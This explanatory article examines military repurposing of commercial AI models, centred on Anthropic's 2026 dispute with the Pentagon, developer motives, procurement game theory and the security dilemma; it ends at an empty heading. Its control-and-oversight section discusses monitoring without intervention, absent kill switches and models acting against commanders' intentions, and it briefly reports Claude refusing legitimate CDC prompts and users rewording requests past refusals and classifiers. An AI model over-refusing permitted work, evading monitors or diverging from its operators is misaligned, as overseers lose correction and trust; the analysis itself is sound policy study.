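# Military use of advanced AI: why developers and armed forces pursue it, and what happens to oversight and control

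## What does repurposing an AI system for military use involve?

Repurposing an AI system for military use means taking a model that a company built for civilian customers and giving it a military task, operator and setting. Most of these models are large language models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then produce answers, computer code or plans on request. Developers, the companies that train these models, do not train them for any one job, so a customer can use a general-purpose model in ways its developer never planned.

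Repurposing an AI system for military use can involve changing very little or adapting the model itself. When a military clerk asks a chatbot to shorten a memo, little changes except the user. Anthropic, a San Francisco company, made larger changes to its general-purpose model, Claude. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of versions that Anthropic adapted from its existing model for national security users only. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, these versions refuse less often when a user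 gives them classified material, read intelligence and defence documents better, and are stronger in certain languages and in interpreting cybersecurity data.

That arrangement was ending by the autumn of 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other suppliers. Claude is still the most useful case because the lawsuit put on record details that suppliers and armed forces normally keep private.

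### Dual use

A dual-use technology is one that serves both civilian and military purposes. Some start in the military, such as the Global Positioning System, which the US military built to guide its own forces and later opened to civilians. Claude went from civilian to military use. When Anthropic and Palantir, a data-analysis company, announced in November 2024 that they would offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies, Palantir promoted it with the example of an insurer. The insurer had automated much of its underwriting with 78 AI agents (programs that carry out a task in several steps with little prompting), which cut a two-week process to three hours. Palantir promised the US government the same advantage. The figures come from a vendor, but the pitch shows that the companies thought the product needed little change.

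Whether a technology moves from military to civilian use or the other way affects who controls it. The US military kept running the GPS satellites after opening them to civilians, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It could do this because every receiver depended on its satellites. An AI developer that sells to an armed force may lack this kind of control, since the customer can run the model on networks the developer cannot access.

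### The range of military uses

The Pentagon's definition of AI covers any machine that performs tasks normally requiring human intelligence, from office software to programs that steer vehicles. Pentagon components had reported 378 separate uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. Only some of these uses involve language models. One way to sort them all is by what happens when the system is wrong.

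Office work is the lowest-stakes use, since a mistake usually just wastes somebody's time. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reported that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI assistants, drew more than 1.7 million users between its launch in December 2025 and the end of August 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* lists the tasks that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has in mind for them, such as summarizing policy documents and drafting contracting papers and compliance checklists. Any large company has similar tasks, and language models do them well.

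Logistics comes next in order of consequence. The Pentagon has suggested that supply officers use Grok, another commercial assistant on the platform, to manage supply chains. A hypothetical in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* suggests that this use is riskier than it seems, so the order is only a rough guide. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom imagined a system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. If someone asked which units would struggle over the next 60 days, the system could combine these sources into a list of the force's weak points, which no single document contained.

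Intelligence analysts use language models alongside computer vision, an older kind of AI that learns from labelled pictures. Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017, uses computer vision to detect and identify objects in imagery and video so that analysts know where to look. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Good Morning America (2026) that in about 2019 a model given drone imagery "would say there are 20 people in this photo". A language model can continue the analysis by translating intercepted messages, comparing reports, and summarising what a hundred documents have in common.

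Language models suit cyber operations because computer code is text. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists autonomously completing complex software projects for offensive and defensive cyber operations among Claude's defence applications. At the US Army's 101st Airborne Division, an AI agent cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to the head of the team that built the agent. Offensive operations should rank higher in the order than the word "software" suggests, because the model's output can do damage directly, without a separate weapon.

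Language models are also suited to planning, and Anthropic lists strategic planning and operational support among the uses of Claude Gov. A planner might ask one for three ways to move a brigade and the weaknesses of each. Such software is a decision-support system, which means it informs or recommends a military decision that a person then makes.

Target recommendation is also decision support, with lives at stake. AI can shorten the time a force needs to identify and strike a target, as an Associated Press report carried by Newsmax in May 2026 noted, drawing on the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute. The job has at least two parts, which suit different kinds of AI. Computer vision and other sensor software, often running on the vehicle itself, are suited to finding the object. The US Army plans to equip its future XM30 infantry fighting vehicle with sensors that will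 detect and track enemy drones in real time, and the US Navy is putting automatic target recognition on uncrewed boats. Both examples come second-hand from *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), a summary of GAO findings by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. A language model is more plausible for the other part, which involves gathering what is known about the object, weighing it against other candidates and writing the recommendation. It is a separate and harder problem to determine how much of the decision stays with the person who approves it.

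Autonomous weapon systems are at the top of the order. Once someone has activated them, they select and attack targets without further human action. A general-purpose language model is least plausible as the main component here, because steering, sensing and aiming call for small, fast programs that run on board. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that the company's models cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need a model on the device and the Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, that is, from remote data centres.

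The argument holds for a weapon that must keep working when its radio link fails. It is weaker for a weapon that stays connected, and it does not apply when a cloud model picks the target and simpler software on the weapon does the rest. Language models may also move out of the data centre. According to Report, the US Marine Corps is testing networks of AI agents for battalions and smaller units that have lost contact with headquarters. Such agents would presumably have to run on equipment the unit carries. Anthropic objects to this use for a different reason. It told the court that it had neither trained nor tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare.

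### From developer to operator

Other companies usually stand between the developer of a model and the officer who uses it. In the November 2024 arrangement, Anthropic was the developer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) was the cloud host, supplying the computers and a managed service for running the model. Palantir was the integrator, the contractor that builds a model into a larger product. It placed Claude inside its AI Platform, where agencies could use the model on large volumes of their own data, and ran the system in an environment with Impact Level 6 accreditation. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), this level covers classified data up to one step below top secret. Few companies hold that accreditation, and a developer without it needs the help of a host and an integrator to reach a classified network, which gives those companies considerable influence.

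The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, as operators, decided what to use the model for, wrote the prompts and acted on the answers. The District Court found that cloud providers and the Pentagon tested the security and evaluated the behaviour of each new Claude model before it went into operational use. It also found that Anthropic neither performed nor supervised the evaluation and only responded to feedback. A Claude model does not change after delivery, so to alter it, Anthropic has to train a new model and the operator has to install that model in place of the old one.

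The companies that offered Claude on their platforms agreed to Anthropic's terms of use, so the limits on the Pentagon's use of the model came partly from its own contractors' agreements with Anthropic. Anthropic also had a direct agreement with the Pentagon from July 2025, one of four the department signed with AI developers that summer.

The transfer happens when the operator takes over the day-to-day running of the model from the developer. It can be more or less complete. OpenAI says it stays involved by running its own safety software in the cloud and having security-cleared engineers work alongside the government. A developer may also drop out altogether. If it publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, an operator can run and alter the model without asking anyone. Nvidia and Reflection, which both make open-source models, were among the seven companies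 that agreed in May 2026 to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

### Three layers of protection

A commercial model reaches civilian users with three protections, which the District Court describes for Claude. The first is training. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, which also leads it to decline certain requests. These refusals are a learned tendency, not a fixed rule, so the model can fail to refuse when it should and can also decline legitimate requests.

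The next layer is safety classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers while the model is in use. They can flag an exchange and sometimes block it. Unlike training, this layer depends on someone keeping the programs running and responding to what they find.

The outermost layer of restrictions on an AI system is the usage policy, a contractual list of what the customer may not do. Anthropic's policy for civilian users forbids, among other things, designing weapons and monitoring people without their consent. A contract cannot prevent misuse by itself, but it gives the developer grounds to act once it learns of a breach.

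If a civilian user asks for help designing a weapon, the model may decline. If the user rewords the request and gets an answer, a classifier may catch the exchange. If the classifier misses it, the user has still broken the contract, and the developer can cut off the service if it finds out.

The same protections can get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. An armed force would run into such refusals far more often, which is why a developer loosens the protections for it. Claude Gov had only some of them. Which protections remain after a model is transferred depends on who runs it afterwards.

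### Control and oversight

Control is the power to change, limit or stop what a system does. Oversight is the power to see what it does and to hold someone to account for it. A party can have one without the other, although people often treat them as the same thing. For example, an inspector who reads a system's complete log every week may have no authority to switch it off, and a technician who can switch it off but never sees the log will not know when to do so.

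Claude Gov included monitoring software that gave each prompt a risk score and recorded it. The software could not intervene or affect the model's behaviour, so it served only for oversight. Anthropic had no access to the scores, so it could not use them for oversight.

"Loss of control" therefore means different things depending on who loses it. A developer loses control when it can no longer change, limit or stop its model. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that once the Pentagon had deployed its model, the company could not observe it, had no technical means to affect it and had no "kill switch".

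An operator loses control of an AI system when the system acts against the commander's intention or when an outsider interferes with it. The Pentagon cited the risk of outside interference as a reason for breaking with Anthropic. In a March 2026 memorandum, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The District Court found nothing in the government's record to show how Anthropic could do this. A developer with no access to a model cannot sabotage it, but also cannot repair or recall it. Shutting the developer out also does not stop the model itself from acting against the commander's intention. Neither side disputed that a language model can produce answers that diverge from its trainers' goals, or that the risk grows when it acts with little human supervision.

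In much writing on AI safety, "loss of control" has a third, broader meaning, which is that no human in the company, the armed force or the government can correct or stop the system. Transferring a model from its developer to a military commander does not cause this, because the commander can normally still turn it off. The disputes over military AI up to 2026, and most of the evidence, concern control lost by developers and by operators. Together, those losses could still be worse than either alone, because if the developer cannot see the model and the operator has stopped checking it, nobody can notice that it has gone wrong.

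## Why do AI developers take military work?

A developer that transfers a model to an armed force can lose the ability to see what the model does or to stop it. Developers accept this partly because they want revenue, the government's goodwill and access to secret information. Some also believe that democracies need the technology, or hope to shape how the military uses it, and most have reason to fear that a rival will supply it if they do not. In public, developers emphasize democracy and national security, while contracts and court filings give some evidence of their other motives.

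### The July 2025 agreements

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Each award would pay up to $200 million for workflows built on AI agents (CDAO, 2025), though a company may receive much less. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to build prototypes.

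Most of the terms stayed secret until The Intercept, a US news site, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to build tools for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four agreements include a provision for sharing information in both directions.

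Under that provision, the Pentagon can give the companies test data drawn from military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies give the Pentagon access to their best models, briefings on how the models perform and where the technology is heading, and comments on its AI strategy. They also forecast the risks their future models may pose and send engineers and policy staff to tabletop exercises that simulate real-world scenarios. Google agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.

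### Revenue and the cost of refusing

If the Pentagon spent the whole ceiling evenly over two years, each company would receive $100 million a year. OpenAI's run rate, which projects a company's recent sales over a full year, was over $20 billion in 2025, as Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). $100 million is 0.5% of $20 billion, and the true share was probably lower, since the run rate was above $20 billion and the Pentagon may not have spent up to the ceiling. A company of that size seems unlikely to take on security vetting, secrecy and angry staff for this sum alone.

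The agreements look more valuable as a way into a growing market. When Anthropic sued the government in March 2026, Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of its public sector business, put annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts at more than $150 million (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). He expected more than $500 million from all public sector customers in 2026 and several billion a year within five years. Google had similar hopes when it took its first well-known military AI contract in 2017. Fortune (2018) described that contract as part of a push into government cloud services, which Amazon and Microsoft dominated.

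A developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms can lose far more than one contract. In February 2026 Anthropic declined to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. The government responded with a federal ban and a supply chain risk designation, a legal finding that bars a supplier from certain contracts. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, told a court that these measures could cut the company's 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. Even $2 billion would be 20 times what Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon could bring in a year. Rao also expected the company to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers that depend on the Pentagon.

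Some of the damage came from customers with no military business. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, told the court that a partner had replaced Claude with a rival model in a project for the US Food and Drug Administration, eliminating more than $100 million in expected revenue. Talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million had run into trouble, another customer had paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology firm had halved a $10 million one. These deals total about $300 million, but Anthropic had not yet signed much of that business.

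Anthropic had to show serious harm to get a court order against the government, so its executives had reason to choose high estimates. Rao's figure also depended on how many customers would interpret the ban as broadly as possible. A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected. He was describing its legal reach, but it alarmed more customers than it legally covered, and he had his own reason to sound reassuring. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures on 26 March, which limited the losses, so nobody can now check the forecast.

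A federal appeals court hearing a parallel case under another statute gave less weight to the same losses. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The court ruled against Anthropic in September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Only a small part of the billions in Rao's forecast came from the lost contract. The rest came from the government's penalties. The government did not retaliate in this way when Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018. The companies that signed in July 2025 had little reason to expect penalties like those of 2026, so fear of them does not explain why they signed, though it may help explain why a supplier would stay. Trade associations for government contractors told the District Court that their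 members now feared similar treatment.

### Goodwill and secret information

Besides military contracts, developers need security clearances from the US government for their staff and buildings, sell to civilian agencies, and have a stake in how the government regulates AI. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. It gained approval to handle sensitive unclassified data in June 2025, the Pentagon agreement in July, and an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government in August. The District Court sets out this sequence, but the sequence does not prove that one approval led to the next. Stronger evidence that these relationships are linked came in February 2026, when civilian agencies with no part in the dispute began to drop Claude within hours of the President's order.

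Yet a company could be out of favour and still win an award. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that before xAI's award, Musk and President Trump had fallen out publicly, and Trump had threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had also recently produced a series of racist and antisemitic comments. xAI still won an award with the same $200 million ceiling as the other firms, and it announced a product line called Grok for Government.

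Amodei suspected that politics mattered more than this. In a leaked internal memo, he wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. He later apologised for the tone and said the memo did not reflect his considered views. Companies have little reason to say openly that they take military work to please a government, so the claim that they do rests mostly on inference.

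Access to secret information is easier to document as a motive, because the contracts mention it. Developers cannot see classified work from outside, and they could use test data from that work to find where their models fail. Knowing the Pentagon's plans for AI would also help developers prepare for the next contract. Anthropic said it would fine-tune prototypes on Pentagon data, which means training an existing model further on narrower material. The contracts also include plans to refine the companies' models repeatedly for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

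But these clauses only permit the Pentagon to share information, and the released pages do not show how much it shared. Secrecy rules would also make it hard for a company to use lessons from a classified briefing in a civilian product. The information is most likely to help a company sell more to the Pentagon.

Advising the Pentagon could benefit the companies as much as the briefings they receive. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She said their forecasts offer little evidence and favour risks that benefit the companies, such as an AI arms race. A developer's warning about an arms race also gives the Pentagon a reason to buy its products. The Pentagon defends the arrangement by arguing that the companies know before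 anyone else what their next models will do, and one stated purpose of the contracts is to avoid "strategic surprise". The companies may have both this early knowledge and a conflict of interest, and the Pentagon could ask independent experts to check the forecasts it receives.

### Belief and influence

The main reason Amodei gives is that he believes deeply in using AI to defend the United States and other democracies, as he wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) in the week the dispute came to a head. Such a statement is hard to test when acting on the belief also brings in customers, so the useful cases are those where acting on it costs the developer money.

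Amodei said Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That figure, which is the company's own, exceeds the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. After the designation, Anthropic also offered the Pentagon its models at nominal cost until the department had changed suppliers. That offer is weaker evidence that the company is willing to give up revenue, since it still wanted the customer back and would not have wanted the blame for a gap in supply during a war.

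Google has given a similar reason. When it revised its AI principles in February 2025, it wrote that democracies should lead in AI development and mentioned a global competition for leadership. Google may sincerely believe this, but acting on it opened a market to the company and had no obvious downside. The claim that states are competing for AI leadership is also central to the Pentagon's case for commercial AI.

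Belief can also lead a company to refuse some military uses of its AI. In the same statement, Amodei argued that a few uses of AI could undermine democratic values, including mass surveillance of Americans. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current models too unreliable, but he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

A developer may take military work to influence how the armed forces use its model. The argument is that someone will supply the Pentagon anyway, and a careful supplier can set conditions, train users and notice problems that a careless one would miss. Anthropic's two restrictions stayed in place throughout its work for the Pentagon, and Amodei said that, to his knowledge, they had not slowed the adoption of Claude. He also offered to work with the Pentagon to make autonomous weapons more reliable, but it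 did not accept.

OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February 2026 has a section on "System Oversight", which the company appears to have gained by bargaining, but the government redacted all of the section's text. The same amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military commands. The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents it received on Google's and xAI's agreements, but it was still waiting for records of their classified deployments, so the comparison is incomplete.

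Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies AI in war, doubts that such influence amounts to much. She told The Intercept that the companies declared firm limits on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. That phrase can cover software agents and unarmed vehicles, so it does not prove that anyone broke a promise. It is harder to rebut her broader point that the companies were much more closely involved in military development than their public statements suggested.

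Influence also depends on being willing to leave, because a supplier has little to bargain with if the Pentagon knows it will accept any terms. But leaving ends the supplier's influence. In 2026, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in negotiations with the Pentagon but kept two, and it lost the Pentagon as a customer.

### If one developer refuses, another can supply

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised the company's concerns. OpenAI reportedly finalised its agreement for classified networks three days later, the deadline Hegseth had given Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". Google and xAI also reached agreements.

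A simple game shows why this pressure works even on developers that would rather keep their restrictions. Suppose two developers, A and B, sell similar models to one military. Each can hold (insist on its restrictions) or yield (drop them). Half of the military's business is worth 2 to a developer, and all of it is worth 4. Keeping its restrictions is worth 1 more to a developer if it still has the customer. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

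| | B holds | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A yields** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds, A gets 3 by holding and 4 by yielding. If B yields, A gets 0 by holding and 2 by yielding. Whatever B does, A does better by yielding, and the same is true of B. So both yield and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

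The result can change when developers compete repeatedly. Suppose the military awards a new contract every few years, and each developer holds until the other yields, after which both yield for good. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the value a developer places on the next contract relative to the present one. Holding forever is worth 3/(1 − d). Yielding now is worth 4 at once and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives 3 for holding and 4 − 2d for yielding, so holding is at least as good when d is one half or more. A developer that values later contracts enough will therefore keep its restrictions as long as its rival does.

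This only works if each developer can see what the other has agreed to. The Intercept had to sue to see the contracts, and much of what it received was blacked out. Each developer must also expect the next round to matter, but an ultimatum with a deadline makes the current round look decisive. Having more suppliers makes this harder, because it takes only one to abandon the shared position.

A law or binding standard that required both developers to keep the same restrictions would remove the temptation to drop them, because neither could win the other's business by doing so. Each would then get 3. A private pact between competitors would be more fragile and might breach competition law. The buyer can also impose common terms. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Once a buyer enforces such an order, a developer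 must accept the terms or give up that buyer's business.

The game also changes if the military needs both models. A developer that holds then keeps its half of the business and its restrictions, together worth 3, even if its rival yields. Yielding is worth only 2, because the developer no longer wins its rival's share, so both hold. The Pentagon seems to have needed Claude for a while. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities", his order allowed up to six months to replace it, and a senior official was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei on 4 March. But such a need gives a supplier bargaining power only until the military can replace its model.

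The game describes the pressure on developers better than it predicts their choices. In the table, both developers yield, but Anthropic did not. It told the court that giving up its remaining limits would erode the purpose for which its founders created the company, so it evidently valued those limits at more than the 1 point in the table. The game may also be wrong about xAI, which may never have wanted such restrictions. OpenAI denies that it yielded, saying that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapon systems and high-stakes automated decisions.

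### How the companies changed their rules

Google joined Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage, in September 2017, and wrote its first rules on military AI after a dispute over the project. Diane Greene, then the head of Google Cloud, said in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018) that the overall intent of the work was to save lives. She also announced that the company would complete the contract and seek no further Maven work.

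In June 2018 Google published principles that listed four kinds of AI it would not build, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The pledge was narrow enough that Google could have argued Maven complied, because software that finds objects in drone footage does not have injury as its main purpose.

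In 2018 Google listed uses of AI it would not pursue. The list ruled out weapons regardless of their benefits, while other technology that might cause harm was allowed if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. By February 2025 Google had dropped the list. *Responsible AI* replaced it with three broad principles and a promise to follow international law and human rights and to assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. A weapons project could then pass if Google judged the benefits large enough.

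A year earlier, in January 2024, OpenAI had removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" use from its terms. The Intercept describes both this and Google's change as retreats from earlier commitments. In November 2024, Meta opened its Llama models, whose weights it publishes, to US defence agencies and their contractors.

Anthropic made exceptions for government customers instead of rewriting its rules for everyone. By January 2026, according to the District Court, its policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. The company had ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare from the start.

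OpenAI, Meta and Google all loosened their rules on military use within little more than a year, before the awards of July 2025. They faced no apparent penalty for refusing, so they were not giving in to threats of the kind Anthropic later faced. The sequence fits the idea that each company that entered the market gave the others more to lose by staying out. Other explanations fit equally well, including that the models had become far more useful to armed forces and that all the companies faced the same eager customer.

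### Employee protest

The strongest pressure against military work has come from employees. In April 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018) reproduces part of it. The signatories asked Google to cancel Maven and to promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They appealed to conscience and warned that the contract would make it harder for Google to compete for talent, which was a credible threat when few people could do the work. About a dozen employees resigned. More than 700 academics wrote in support and asked Google to give up military technology altogether (The Intercept, 2018).

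The protesters won substantial concessions. Google did not renew the contract, and within days it published the principles. Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) quoted a celebratory email to the signatories, which said Greene had also promised not to pursue similar Pentagon contracts.

The protesters did not get everything they asked for. Google worked on Maven until the contract ran out, and it never promised to stay out of warfare technology in general. Its pledge on weapons lasted less than seven years. Maven continued with other suppliers, and by July 2025 the CDAO was using Maven Smart System as one of its channels for bringing commercial language models to military users.

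In 2026 Google went ahead with a new Pentagon deal despite strong opposition from its employees (Fortune, 2026). One explanation in the article is that AI-driven automation is reducing headcounts across the industry, which makes it harder for employees to organise the kind of resistance that helped to end the Maven contract. Employees are less able to threaten to resign when they already fear losing their jobs.

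The type of product may matter too. Maven required Google's engineers to do identifiable work for a particular military customer, which they could refuse. A general-purpose model already exists when the Pentagon asks for it, so the people who trained it have no separate project to refuse. The commercial risk had also changed. The 2018 letter warned that military work would damage Google's brand, but in 2026 Anthropic's break with the Pentagon brought worried inquiries from more than 100 business customers.

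Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in its dispute, filing a brief in a personal capacity in the appeals court in March 2026. In the California case, 38 people who work at major AI companies argued in a brief that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from debating the dangers of the technology. The District Court cited this brief when it found that the government's measures would deter people from speaking out, which the government had not contested. The court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour in August, but the brief probably did not decide the case. Neither lawsuit could change the contracts that the employees' own companies had signed.

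The two-developer game suggests why protest across several companies could achieve more than protest at one. Suppose that angry staff, by resigning or putting off recruits, can reduce a developer's payoff from yielding. If the rival has already yielded, yielding is worth 2 and holding is worth nothing, so staff must reduce the payoff by more than 2 to make holding the better choice. If the rival is holding, yielding is worth only 1 more than holding, so a reduction of just over 1 is enough. Employees too weak to restrain their own company alone might therefore succeed if employees at its rival were also protesting.

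## Why do militaries want commercial models without the supplier's restrictions?

Armed forces buy general-purpose models because private companies make better ones than a military could make itself. But developers build these models mainly for civilian customers, so they train the models to refuse some requests and set a usage policy. The Pentagon wants the models but objects to both the refusals and the policy.

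### Why armed forces buy models instead of building them

Training a leading model takes scarce researchers and vast numbers of specialised chips, and private companies have most of both. The Pentagon spends little on AI by comparison. Paul Scharre, a researcher on military AI, puts the spending at roughly 1% of the department's budget, according to a summary of his interview with Luisa Rodriguez. The Intercept describes that budget as nearly a trillion dollars, which would put AI spending at a little under $10 billion a year. In his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote of using the "hundreds of billions" that private investors were putting into American AI. He also ordered the use of special hiring and pay powers, which suggests that ordinary government jobs do not attract enough of the people he wants.

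Buying a model is also faster than building one, because a military laboratory that started today would have to catch up with companies that release new models every few months. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported that Under Secretary Emil Michael promised the Pentagon would "match the velocity of America's AI industry".

A military that buys a model instead of training its own gets one whose developer has already decided what it will decline to do. Those decisions look like a bigger disadvantage to a government that believes it is in a race.

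### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the problem behind such races a security dilemma, which Robert Jervis analysed in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Suppose states A and B would both prefer that neither built a certain weapon. A cannot see inside B's laboratories, so it cannot confirm that B is holding back. If A holds back and B does not, A is exposed, so A builds the weapon as insurance. B sees A's programme, cannot tell whether it is meant for defence or attack, and starts its own. A takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and both states have spent money without becoming safer.

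Whether a state arms can depend on how much it trusts its rival, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, arming against a restrained rival 3, arming against an armed rival 2, and restraint against an armed rival 0. If state A thinks there is a probability p that state B is restrained, restraint is worth 4p to A on average, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better only if p is above two thirds. A state that is 60% confident in its rival's restraint will therefore arm, but it would choose restraint if inspections raised its confidence to 70%.

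Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when weapons for the two look alike. AI meets the second condition, because the same language model can summarise maintenance reports or rank targets. Its copies, unlike missiles, do not show up in satellite photographs for inspectors to count. A state that promised not to use AI for targeting would therefore struggle to prove that it had kept its word. Whether AI makes attack easier than defence is less clear, but according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), current evidence may favour defence.

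American and Chinese officials often talk as the theory would predict. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a "race to achieve global dominance". In March 2026 a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about reports that the Pentagon wanted AI tools to probe China's power grids for weaknesses. A person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking had called this a response to "what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails". The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that the US had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

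About a week later, a reporter asked China's defence ministry about the American demand for unrestricted military use of AI. Its spokesperson, Jiang Bin, said that people must keep control of all relevant weapon systems (China Daily, 2026). He added that China opposed using a lead in AI to seek absolute military dominance (Tencent News, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*). The Pentagon cannot check whether the Chinese armed forces follow that principle. Qi (2026) writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* that President Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of those forces.

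Many scholars still reject the phrase "arms race". In CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, he also argues that military spending on AI is growing far more slowly than spending does in real arms races, and that the contest looks like an ordinary security dilemma. A literature review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), found broad agreement that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race but could include one in military applications.

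The American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that "race" is the wrong word for military AI because there is no finish line. They add that leads are short because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads, such as the one in stealth aircraft, have lasted for decades, but those depended on factories and manufacturing know-how. If rivals usually catch up within months, an armed force loses little by taking a few extra weeks to test a model, though it could lose a lot by falling years behind.

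Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of an AI race can start one, because each government sees the other's spending as a threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that China may feel compelled to race even if it is not racing now.

Qi, who teaches at Peking University, thinks the security dilemma understates the problem, because both governments want more than to preserve their present position. In the example above, that would raise the value of arming against a restrained rival from 3 to perhaps 5. Arming is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any p, so a state would arm even if it were certain of its rival's restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Capri (2026) calls the contest over military AI in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* But the motive he describes, fear of falling victim to the other side, fits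 the first set of numbers just as well. Better inspection could slow the contest if he and Jervis are right about fear, but if Qi is right about ambition, slowing it would also take an agreement with penalties for cheating.

The dilemma explains why the Pentagon is in a hurry better than it explains why the Pentagon objects to Anthropic's two remaining restrictions. The ban on using Claude in lethal autonomous warfare could matter in a war with China, but the ban on mass surveillance of Americans would make little difference to one.

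### The January 2026 memorandum

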